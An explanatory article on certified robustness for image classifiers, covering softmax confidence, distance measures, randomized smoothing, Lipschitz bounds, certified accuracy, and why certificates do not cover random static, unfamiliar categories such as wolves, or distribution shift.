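# Why robustness guarantees for classifiers do not cover random noise or unfamiliar categories

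## What a robustness guarantee promises

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, or classes. A robust classifier is trained to make it hard to change a picture's assigned class by altering the picture slightly. Some robust classifiers also come with a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration below a stated size will change the class assigned to a given picture. Researchers developed certificates for critical uses such as self-driving cars, medical imaging and malware detection, where a tampered input could do damage.

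A certificate covers less than the word "guarantee" suggests. A classifier can label random static "frog", or a wolf "dog", and still have a valid certificate for that label. This is partly because of how classifiers choose a label and partly because of how the proof is worded.

### Scores that always add up to one

The network inside a classifier takes in a picture, which is just a long list of pixel values, and puts out K numbers, one for each of its K classes. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the label is whichever class has the largest. Most classifiers then apply a formula called softmax, which turns the logits z₁ to z_K into shares:

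share of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The largest share is the classifier's confidence. For example, a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, might give a photo a logit of 2 for dog and −1 for cat. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁻¹ is about 0.37, dog's share is 7.39/7.76, or 95%, and cat's is 5%.

Because of the division, the shares of the listed classes always add up to one, so softmax cannot output "none of these". The closest it can come is an even split, 50% each for cat and dog. That happens only when the logits are equal, and nothing in the formula makes them equal for a strange picture.

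Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8 and −11 give the same 95% as 2 and −1. Even if the network gave both classes very low scores for an image that was neither a cat nor a dog, the softmax probabilities would not show that the scores were low.

### Small changes that flip the label

Certificates are a response to adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, traces the discovery to Battista Biggio and colleagues, who approached it as a security problem, and independently to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who named the phenomenon. Such alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

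Papers commonly measure a "slight" change to a picture in one of two ways. The l-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l-2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a grey picture has four pixels with values from 0 to 255, and somebody changes one pixel by 3 and another by 4, the l-infinity distance is 4 and the l-2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so these distances become 4/255 and 5/255.

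An l-infinity limit lets every pixel change a little at once, while an l-2 limit restricts the combined change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread across many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l-2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8. The same number means very different things in the two measures. In a 32 by 32 colour picture, which holds 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an l-infinity distance of 8/255 but an l-2 distance of about 1.7.

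### Testing by attack and proving

The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, an attack algorithm searches for the small alteration that most increases the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The network is then trained on the altered picture. The search can miss a worse alteration, which is why *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes this kind of training as working on a lower bound of the worst-case loss.

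Testing such a network has the same weakness, because a failed attack does not rule out that another would succeed. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that had looked sound.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. Write f(x) for the class that the classifier gives to picture x. A certificate at x with certified radius r is a proof that

for every x′ with distance(x′, x) ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

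The formula for the guarantee includes only the picture x, its close neighbours and the label the classifier chose, not the true label or the training data. Brau and colleagues state that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, so if the classifier is confidently wrong at x, it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

A network can be robust even when no one can prove it in practice. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The network still classified 72.41% of the test pictures correctly under alterations of up to 2/255 in l-infinity. They then ran a verifier, a program that looks for a proof of robustness, and it could not certify any of the first ten pictures in 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust at those pictures despite the lack of proof. Exact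 verification is computationally very hard (NP-hard), so a practical method needs either a cruder bound or a network built to make the proof easy.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited this to find altered pictures that changed the classifier's label despite being inside the computed radius. They succeeded up to 15% of the time on a network that reads handwritten digits. That rate applies when ordinary software, which also rounds, measures the size of the alteration. Under a stricter measurement, the rate was lower but not zero. They propose tracking the rounding error through the calculation. Whether an implementation does this matters to anyone relying on a certificate at the very edge of its radius.

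### Three ways to get a radius

Interval bound propagation tries to prove that a classifier's decision holds within a given radius r. It replaces each pixel value v with the interval from v − r to v + r and passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. Mao and colleagues give a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output and y both lie between 0 and 2. If y were the dog logit minus the cat logit, the cat logit could not exceed the dog logit anywhere in that region. In a full classifier, the proof succeeds when the lowest possible logit of the chosen class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class. But the method doesn't track how quantities depend on each other (if x lies between −1 and 1, it bounds x − x between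 −2 and 2 instead of at zero), and the bounds get looser with every layer. Networks therefore need special training to keep the intervals narrow, and researchers often use a slower verifier with tighter bounds for the final check.

A Lipschitz bound gives a radius directly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. For a classifier whose logits obey such a bound in l-2, the gap between the top two logits can shrink by at most √2 × L per unit of distance, so the label is safe up to

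r = (top logit − runner-up) / (√2 × L).

With logits of 2 and −1 and L = 4, the radius is 3/5.66, or about 0.53. With L = 4,000 it would be about 0.0005, so a large gap alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on L, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually too pessimistic to be useful. Designers avoid this problem by building every layer with a constant of 1. Computing the certificate then takes no more than one run of the network.

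Randomized smoothing takes any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one around it. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to the picture many times over, asks the base classifier for a label each time, and returns the most common one. If the top class wins with probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed label cannot change within an l-2 radius of

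r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse-normal function, gives the point below which a standard normal variable falls with a given probability. If σ = 0.5 and dog wins 90% of the votes to cat's 10%, the inverse-normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If dog won 99% of the votes, the radius would rise to 1.16. The theorem holds for any picture and any base classifier, so smoothing works with networks of any size.

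Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds with high probability (99.9% in most of these experiments) rather than with certainty. The procedure abstains when the votes are too evenly split. Because this rule only counts votes, the procedure still assigns a class to an unfamiliar picture if the votes agree, so abstaining is not the same as answering "none of these".

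Sampling is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and needed 110 seconds to certify one large photo on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single run, and comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy that sampling gives. But it calibrates these predictions on pictures from the same source as the test pictures, and its probability guarantee applies only to new pictures from that source. The guarantee would therefore not support even the promise of stability for a picture from an unfamiliar category, such as a wolf.

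### Certified accuracy

Each certified radius applies to one picture. To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers choose a radius and report certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at that radius or a larger one. Every test picture must have a correct label among the classifier's categories, so a picture of a wolf cannot be used to test a cat-and-dog classifier this way. Test sets normally come from the same source as the training data.

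On ImageNet, the standard collection of photos in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at an l-2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. At the time, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on ImageNet. The next large step was *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators, to clean up each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. Sun, Mao and Vechev ran that method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and certified 64.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5. Their own method, which picks the noise strength for each picture, certified 60.6% at that radius, but it still certified 17% at radius 2.0, where the older method at the same setting fell to zero.

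Methods that prove their radius with certainty still have much lower certified accuracy than smoothing. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters and reached 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1.0, where smoothing reaches 52.4%.

On CIFAR-10, which is easier, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, about 21 percentage points above Sun and colleagues' figure for diffusion-based smoothing with off-the-shelf parts. On ImageNet, the same method does worse than the diffusion-based ones. For l-infinity, Melis and colleagues have the best figure at 2/255, but at 8/255 their 35.8% is lower than the figure for SortNet, an older network with a specialised design.

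| Pictures | Distance and radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 0.5 | 78.2% | 90.1% | *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% | Melis and colleagues |
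| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 40.4% (SortNet) | 54.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l-2, 0.5 | 64.4% (diffusion and smoothing) | 74.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l-2, 1.0 | 52.4% (diffusion and smoothing) | 74.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l-2, 1.0, proved with certainty | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

These radii are small, and the certified neighbourhoods take up a tiny part of the space of possible pictures.

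### A wolf and a square of static

A classifier's ability to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones is measured separately from its robustness. An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from anywhere else, such as a picture of a dog in fog, a wolf or pure static. An OOD detector scores each input, often using just the classifier's confidence, and lets the classifier answer only if the score is above a threshold.

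AUROC and FPR95 are two measures of how well the score separates in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. If the confidence is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on four dogs (in-distribution) and 0.92 and 0.70 on two wolves (OOD), the dog scores higher in five of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 62.5%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. If 60 of 100 wolves clear that threshold, the FPR95 is 60%.

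Park and colleagues note that confidence scores and OOD detectors do not certify any neighbourhood of the input. Certifying a neighbourhood also does not establish how confident the classifier should be or whether the input is OOD, as the cat-and-dog classifier shows.

Suppose the dog-and-cat classifier, with the same Lipschitz constant of 4 as before, is given an image of a wolf. A wolf looks much like a dog, so the logits might again be 2 for dog and −1 for cat. Softmax converts this gap of 3 to 95% confidence, and the Lipschitz formula converts it to a certified radius of 0.53. With two classes, confidence and radius both rise with the gap, so the more confidently this classifier labels the wolf a dog, the larger the certified radius for that label.

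The same arithmetic applies to random pixels. If they happen to produce logits of 3 and −2, the classifier labels the image "dog" with more than 99% confidence and a certified radius of 0.88. The proof is valid, so every image within 0.88 of the random one does get the label "dog".

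## Distribution shift, unfamiliar categories and inputs with no label

If the cat-and-dog classifier was trained only on photos of cats and dogs in clear weather, then a wolf, random pixels and a dog in fog are all out-of-distribution (OOD). But "dog" is still the correct label for the foggy photo. To judge how a classifier handles an unusual picture, we therefore first need to know whether the picture has a correct label and whether that label is one of the classifier's classes.

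### Three kinds of unusual input

Statisticians treat training data as samples from a probability distribution. Let x be a picture and y a label. Then p(x) describes how often the training source produces x, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for x. For a sharp photo of a dog, p(dog|x) is close to 1. Let q be the distribution of pictures the classifier receives in use.

Distribution shift means that the pictures change but the right labels don't:

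q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x).

A dog in fog is still a dog, even if the training source never produced fog.

An unfamiliar category is a real kind of thing that is missing from the list of classes. If the classes are "cat" and "dog", both are wrong for a picture of a wolf, because q(y|x) puts its probability on "wolf", which is not on the list. Random noise doesn't show anything, so no label is right for it, on the list or off it, and there is no meaningful q(y|x).

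| Kind of input | Example | Right label | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A dog in fog | "Dog" | Answer "dog" |
| Unfamiliar category | A wolf | "Wolf", which is not a class | Refuse |
| Noise input | Random pixels | None | Refuse |

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues use the same formula for distribution shift, but their only other kind of out-of-distribution input is a picture from a class the classifier did not train on. Static belongs to no class, so it needs a separate category. The difference matters to a developer, who can collect wolf photos and add a wolf class but has no class name to add for static.

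The formula for distribution shift assumes that p(y|x) stays the same, but the training data cannot always confirm this. If the training source never produces foggy photos, the data contain no labels for them, so a person has to decide that a dog in fog is still a dog. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), which proves a limit on a classifier's average loss on shifted data, lists the unchanged labels as an assumption.

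Papers use "OOD" and "distribution shift" differently. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls a test set OOD when the classes are the same but the pictures differ, and it excludes new classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) counts new classes as a distribution shift, along with adversarial alterations, computer-generated images, corruptions and pictures that show several classes. A claim that a classifier is "robust to OOD data" may therefore cover dogs in fog but not wolves. From here on, OOD covers every input from another source, and distribution shift covers only inputs for which a training class is still right.

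### When to answer and when to refuse

*Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) gives the example of a smartphone app that recognises dog breeds. If a user points it at a sofa, the app may answer "Bull Terrier" with high confidence. Better breed recognition would not help, because no breed is right for a sofa, so the app has to be able to refuse to answer.

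They contrast the app with an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures get worse as it ages. The things in those pictures still belong to the known classes, so the operator wants to know whether the classifier still labels them correctly. The operator can judge this from many recent pictures together, and can retrain the classifier if its accuracy has dropped. The app must decide about the sofa from a single picture. A system for identifying wild insects should also refuse when it is shown a species that is not on its list, but its developers would want to keep the picture to add the species later.

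Guille-Escuret and colleagues also prefer a correct answer where one is possible, because the system can then carry on with little disruption. But when a corrupted picture has a correct label that the classifier is very unlikely to find, it may be better to pass the picture to a person.

A score for unusualness does not by itself separate new classes from corrupted pictures of known ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested plain softmax confidence as an OOD detector for networks trained on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, the AUROC was 67.3% for new classes and 86.7% for corrupted pictures of known classes. Confidence was therefore better at detecting corruption than new classes, which is a problem for someone who wants to refuse only new classes. They used the strongest available corruptions, so low confidence was probably justified for some of those pictures. A Vision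 Transformer, a newer type of network, detected new classes better than corruptions, with 90.6% and 78.6% respectively. Training a classifier to refuse inputs may also lower its accuracy under distribution shift.

### Near and far

A dog classifier has more trouble rejecting wolves than sofas because wolves look like dogs. Researchers use "near OOD" for inputs that resemble the training data and "far OOD" for inputs that do not. Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish how a picture looks from what it shows. In their scheme, a near OOD picture, such as a picture of a wolf, looks like the training data but shows something else. A far OOD picture differs in both respects. A picture of a dog in thick fog looks different but shows the same thing, so it counts as shifted.

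Common usage is looser. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, papers call CIFAR-100 (similar small photos in a hundred other classes) near OOD and SVHN (photographed house numbers) far OOD. The terms mostly reflect which set is harder to detect, and Mukhoti and colleagues object that they are not based on any measure independent of a particular model.

Their alternative is to train an image generator to make near-OOD pictures that look like the training photos but on which several separately trained classifiers disagree. The method still relies on models. If every classifier confidently called a wolf a dog, the method would treat the wolf as another dog.

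Techapanurak and Okatani's experiments show that unfamiliar categories are much harder to detect when they resemble the familiar ones. They trained networks on 20 dog breeds and used five other breeds, including the Shiba Inu, as the unfamiliar categories. Confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 61.1% when the network was trained from scratch, and 88.7% when it had first been trained on ImageNet. ImageNet includes some of the five "unfamiliar" breeds, and the researchers deliberately kept this overlap because it could easily occur in practice. When the unfamiliar pictures showed more distinct things, such as food or cars, detectors built on ImageNet-trained networks had near-perfect scores.

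### Who decides whether a wolf is a dog

A photo of a Shiba Inu belongs to an unfamiliar category for the 20-breed classifier, but to the "dog" class for the cat-and-dog classifier. Which kind of input a picture is therefore depends on the classifier's list of classes and what their names mean, as well as on the picture itself.

Whether a wolf counts as a dog is a real dispute of this sort. Many zoologists treat the dog as a subspecies of the grey wolf, and if "dog" means any canine, the classifier is right and wolf photos are a distribution shift within the dog class. If "dog" means a domestic dog, the wolf is an unfamiliar category and every certified "dog" label for it is a certified mistake. Neither the pixels nor the certificate can be used to decide between these meanings. The broad meaning may do no harm in an app that sorts holiday photos, but wolves are the most important animals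 to identify with a camera used to guard sheep.

Whoever is responsible for the classifier's use has to make this decision and write down what each class includes, and the training labels have to follow that definition. Some systems make the definition part of the program. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) defines each class by a written table of its parts. Yet when two standard models used the correct table, 93–94% of the unseen-class cases they certified were assigned to the wrong class, mostly a familiar one. A test set needs the same care, and researchers who clean benchmarks have to settle such cases picture by picture.

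Even a careful definition may not settle how to label a wolfdog, the offspring of a wolf and a dog. Experts looking only at a photo may disagree, though the animal's pedigree may settle the question. A developer can set a rule for such cases or have the classifier refuse to label them, but should choose before looking at the test results. Otherwise, the developer could decide each ambiguous case in whichever way improves the score.

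Whether a classifier should label a drawing of a dog as a dog depends on what the classifier is for. Li and colleagues include CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-R, which contain artistic renditions of familiar classes, among their distribution shifts. By that standard, "dog" is the correct label. But a classifier that controls an automatic pet door should reject the drawing, because the door should open only for a real animal.

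A photo of a dog and a cat side by side does not fit neatly into the three kinds. Both labels are on the list, but either one alone is wrong. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a system for detecting dangerous objects classifies a picture of a knife and a hat as safe because it has recognised the hat. Refusing to answer is sensible here too, unless the system can return several labels.

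Fog also has no sharp point at which a dog disappears. As it thickens, a shifted photo of a dog gradually becomes a grey rectangle with no label. The standard definition of corruption robustness ignores this. As *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) gives it, the score is

average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y),

where c(x) is the corrupted picture and y is the original label. The label y stays the same however strong the corruption, so the formula can penalise a classifier for failing on pictures that no person could label either. For training, the same paper makes the label less certain as the distortion gets stronger, and one way it sets the amount is from studies of human vision.

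### How robustness holds up under distribution shift

A certificate for a clear photo of a dog does not normally cover the same scene in fog. Adding 0.1 to every value of a 32 by 32 colour picture brightens it only mildly, but moves it an l-2 distance of about 5.5, eleven times a certified radius of 0.5. Weber (2023) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* that rotation also moves a picture a large pixel distance, even though a single number, the angle, describes the change. The foggy photo therefore needs its own certificate, and several studies have measured how good such certificates are.

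Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. They report the average certified radius, counting it as zero whenever the label is wrong, so a fall in the average combines shorter radii with lost accuracy. With ordinary Gaussian-noise training, the average fell from 0.461 on clean pictures to 0.363 on corrupted ones. On ImageNet it fell from 0.600 to 0.256.

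On CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.435 for corruptions that change fine detail, such as pixel noise and JPEG compression, but 0.301 for those that change broad areas of the picture, such as fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast. Models trained by other methods stayed accurate on these pictures, so difficulty alone does not explain the smaller radius.

Smoothing trains the base classifier on pictures with independent noise in every pixel, which mostly affects fine detail. Sun, Mehra and colleagues therefore added training pictures with changes at every scale, from fine grain to broad patches, and rewarded consistent answers across them. The average radius rose to 0.460 on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, about the same as the original method had on clean pictures, and to 0.384 on the fog group.

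Certified training with interval bounds has equally uneven effects. Mao and colleagues took networks trained on clean handwritten digits and tested them on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions that leave the digits readable. They divided accuracy on the corrupted digits by accuracy on the clean ones. By this ratio, certified training did much better or much worse than standard training, depending on the corruption. It helped when the corruption reduced a digit to its outlines, but both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted digits, so a buyer cannot use certified accuracy to choose a classifier that must work in bad weather.

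Li and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 706 robust models. They measured robustness with attacks instead of proofs, so their results are not guarantees. Their 23 distribution shifts include 15 corruptions and eight alternative test sets with the same classes as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each shift, they attacked the shifted pictures and measured the share that the model still labelled correctly. On average, this share was 18 percentage points lower than on attacked ordinary test pictures for CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks, 20 points lower for CIFAR-10 models trained against l-2 attacks and 27 points lower for ImageNet models. For the first group, the drop was 30 points for fog, 32 for contrast and 38 for artistic renditions.

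The strongest models lost the most percentage points of robustness under distribution shift. The leading CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, while a much weaker one fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. Li and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns. But the leading model kept a slightly larger share of its robustness (63% against 58%) and was still far ahead, so the result doesn't justify choosing a weaker model.

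For most shifts, a model's robustness on shifted pictures rose linearly with its robustness on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues extended these lines and estimated that a model with perfect robustness on ordinary pictures would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures under l-infinity attacks, 71% under l-2 attacks, and 43% on shifted ImageNet pictures. For fog on ImageNet, ten extra points of robustness on ordinary pictures came with about one extra point on foggy ones. These limits assume that future methods will follow the same lines, and some models already depart from them. One method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of nine.

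Accuracy on shifted pictures and resistance to attack are also separate abilities. Li and colleagues found that CARD-Deck, which ranked first on a public leaderboard for corrupted pictures, labelled 83.5% of the shifted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 0.5% once they attacked those pictures. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes among models with the same network design. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that errors under attack closely tracked errors on artificial corruptions, but for natural shifts they added almost nothing to what ordinary accuracy already predicted.

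Standard training is not a safe alternative either. According to *From Snow to Rain* (2026), models trained only on clean pictures can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. Someone who expects fog should test models in fog of several strengths, because one model's lead over another may disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger, according to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023).

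### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

Some guarantees cover whole distributions of pictures. They limit the classifier's average error on every distribution q within a set distance of the training distribution p (a "ball" around p). Each guarantee's meaning depends on the distance measure it uses.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one has to move the training pictures to turn p into q. If half the pictures stay put and half move by 0.5, the distance is at most 0.25. Their classifier adds random noise to each picture once before labelling it. With Gaussian noise of strength σ and l-2 distance, its accuracy on any q within distance ε differs from its accuracy on p by no more than

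erf(ε / (2√2 × σ)),

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. For ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 the limit is about 0.20, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on the training source keeps at least 70% on average. Kumar and colleagues also apply the method to changes in colour, brightness and saturation, measuring distance by the size of the adjustment instead of by the pixels.

This guarantee can cover a dog in odd lighting, but its definition of distance excludes the wolf. Kumar and colleagues count a shift only if each picture keeps its label, and they set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. No training example has the label "wolf", so every training example is infinitely far from a picture of a wolf. Even if only one picture in a million is a wolf, the stream is outside every ball of finite size.

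Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use a distance that does allow some wolves. The Hellinger distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the classifier's error rate on p is e. For every q within Hellinger distance ρ, its error rate is at most

e + 2C√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e), where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²).

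The formula applies when ρ² is no more than 1 − √e. If e = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the error rate is at most about 13%. Because the calculation doesn't depend on the network's internals, Weber and colleagues could compute limits on the error rate of a full-size ImageNet classifier.

Suppose that 2% of the pictures in use are wolves and the rest come from the training source. When a share γ of a stream comes from p and the remainder has no overlap with p, the Hellinger distance is √(1 − √γ). With γ = 0.98 this is about 0.10, so the 13% limit applies. The classifier could get 5% of the ordinary pictures wrong and call every wolf a dog, and its overall error rate would be 6.9%, still within the guarantee.

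Few users know how far their incoming data is from the training distribution. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. The guarantee in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* requires someone to choose its radius or supply a valid upper limit from data. A guarantee that allows for shift can still fail. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows this for methods that return a set of labels meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the method that made no allowance for shift missed that rate every time. The most robust method met it for the two mildest of five corruption strengths, and all the methods got worse as the corruption grew.

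For a stream of only wolves, the Hellinger distance is 1, so the formula no longer applies and the error rate can be as high as 100%. Treating a single wolf photo as a distribution does not help, because a distribution concentrated on one picture is also at distance 1 from a continuous p. For a stream of static, the error rate is undefined until we decide what counts as an error, because static has no right label. If every answer counts as an error, a classifier that always answers has an error rate of 100%.

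## Working out which inputs a certificate covers

The published result for a certified classifier is usually a single number, such as 78% certified accuracy at an l-2 radius of 0.5. That number summarizes thousands of proofs, each about the images near one test image. Whether the proofs cover random noise or an unfamiliar category, such as wolves, depends on how far from each test image they reach and what they establish within that distance.

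### One ball per test picture

All the pictures within distance r of a picture x form a "ball" of radius r with x at its centre. (In l-infinity the ball is really a cube, but mathematicians use the same word.) A test picture counts towards certified accuracy at r only if its label is correct and its own ball has at least that radius. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives these results on five test photos:

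| Photo shows | Classifier's label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | 0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | 0.6 |
| Cat | Cat | 0.3 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.7 |
| Cat | Abstains | None |

Certified accuracy is 40% at radius 0.5, because only the two dogs among the five photos have both a correct label and a large enough certified radius. At radius 0.25, it is 60%. The fourth photo has a larger certified radius than the third, but it never counts because its label is wrong. The 40% is the proportion of photos that meet both conditions at radius 0.5, not a degree of safety that every photo shares, so anyone who wants to know about a particular photo needs that photo's own radius.

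Outside the ball, the label may change immediately or stay the same for a long distance. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, using test images that it had labelled correctly. They found an image with a different label within 1.5 times the certified radius in 17% of cases, and within twice the radius in 53%. In the remaining cases, either the label is stable out to that distance or the attack was too weak to find a change. Jin and colleagues call a certificate "complete" if the label changes immediately beyond the radius. Simple linear classifiers have complete certificates, but the usual methods for neural networks are not guaranteed to produce them.

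With randomized smoothing, the number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same label, the largest radius the method can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, even if the classifier would give every possible picture the same label. A certified accuracy of zero at radius 1.0 may therefore be due to the number of samples rather than the classifier.

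The test photos are a sample, so certified accuracy estimates the share of new photos from the same source that would qualify. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 ImageNet photos, so their 49% at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. For the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, the margin is below one point. A test set of cats and dogs gives no estimate for wolves, however large it is, because it is not a sample of wolves.

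### A constant label can be wrong

Papers often describe a certified radius as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that it is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest picture that the classifier labels differently. The two descriptions agree if the classifier is right about the picture being certified. Researchers can check this on a test set, where they know the true labels, but a user with a new picture usually can't.

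Suppose an attacker has altered a photo of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". The certifier draws its ball around the altered photo, and the nearest picture with a different label may be one that the classifier correctly labels "cat". The certificate then guarantees the attacker's label instead of the correct one. Cullen and colleagues conclude that having a certificate is no evidence about whether someone has tampered with a picture. Certificates for altered pictures may tend to have smaller radii, because attacks often stop just past the point where the label changes, but no theorem guarantees this.

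An extreme example is a classifier that outputs the same class 75% of the time, regardless of its input. If that class is "dog" and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.34 for every picture, including static. On a test set that is half dogs, this classifier has 50% certified accuracy at that radius.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that only the absence of a certificate currently gives a user reliable information. This seems too strong. If a person has checked that the label at the centre is correct, a certificate does rule out any label change within the radius. But the certificate can't replace that check, and the label given to a wolf will never pass it.

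*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that most work on certification concerns one input at a time, because useful properties of an entire complex network are hard to find. Some Lipschitz networks, however, aim for a global property, which is that for any two pictures within distance ε of each other, the classifier gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. This property covers all pictures, including random noise and pictures from unfamiliar categories.

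The global property requires a gap between the regions where the classifier outputs "cat" and "dog". With the Lipschitz constant of 4 from the earlier example and ε = 0.5, the classifier must abstain whenever its two logits differ by less than √2 × 4 × 0.5, or about 2.83. The wolf's logits differed by 3 and the static's by 5, so the classifier still labels both "dog". Abstaining near the boundary between cats and dogs does not prevent errors on pictures that show neither animal but lie far from that boundary.

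A global claim also depends on the program that checks it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that earlier certifiers for global robustness had faults in their design and code that could make them certify outputs that are not robust.

### The distance from a photo to static

To make a 32 by 32 colour picture of static, draw each of its 3,072 values at random between 0 and 1, with every number in that range equally likely. Now compare the static with any fixed picture. If the fixed picture has the value a at some position and the static has the value u, the average squared difference there is

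E[(u − a)²] = 1/12 + (a − 1/2)².

The average squared difference is smallest when a is mid-grey, where it is 1/12. Over all 3,072 values, the squared distance is then at least 3,072/12 = 256 on average, which gives an l-2 distance of at least about 16. If the fixed picture is entirely black or white, the average squared difference is 1/3 per value and the distance is about 32. For any other picture, the distance is between about 16 and 32.

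Static images have so many independent values that their distance from mid-grey hardly varies. It is between 15.6 and 16.4 for more than 99% of them. Certified radii on such pictures are typically around 0.5 to 1, so static is roughly 16 times as far away as a certificate reaches, or more.

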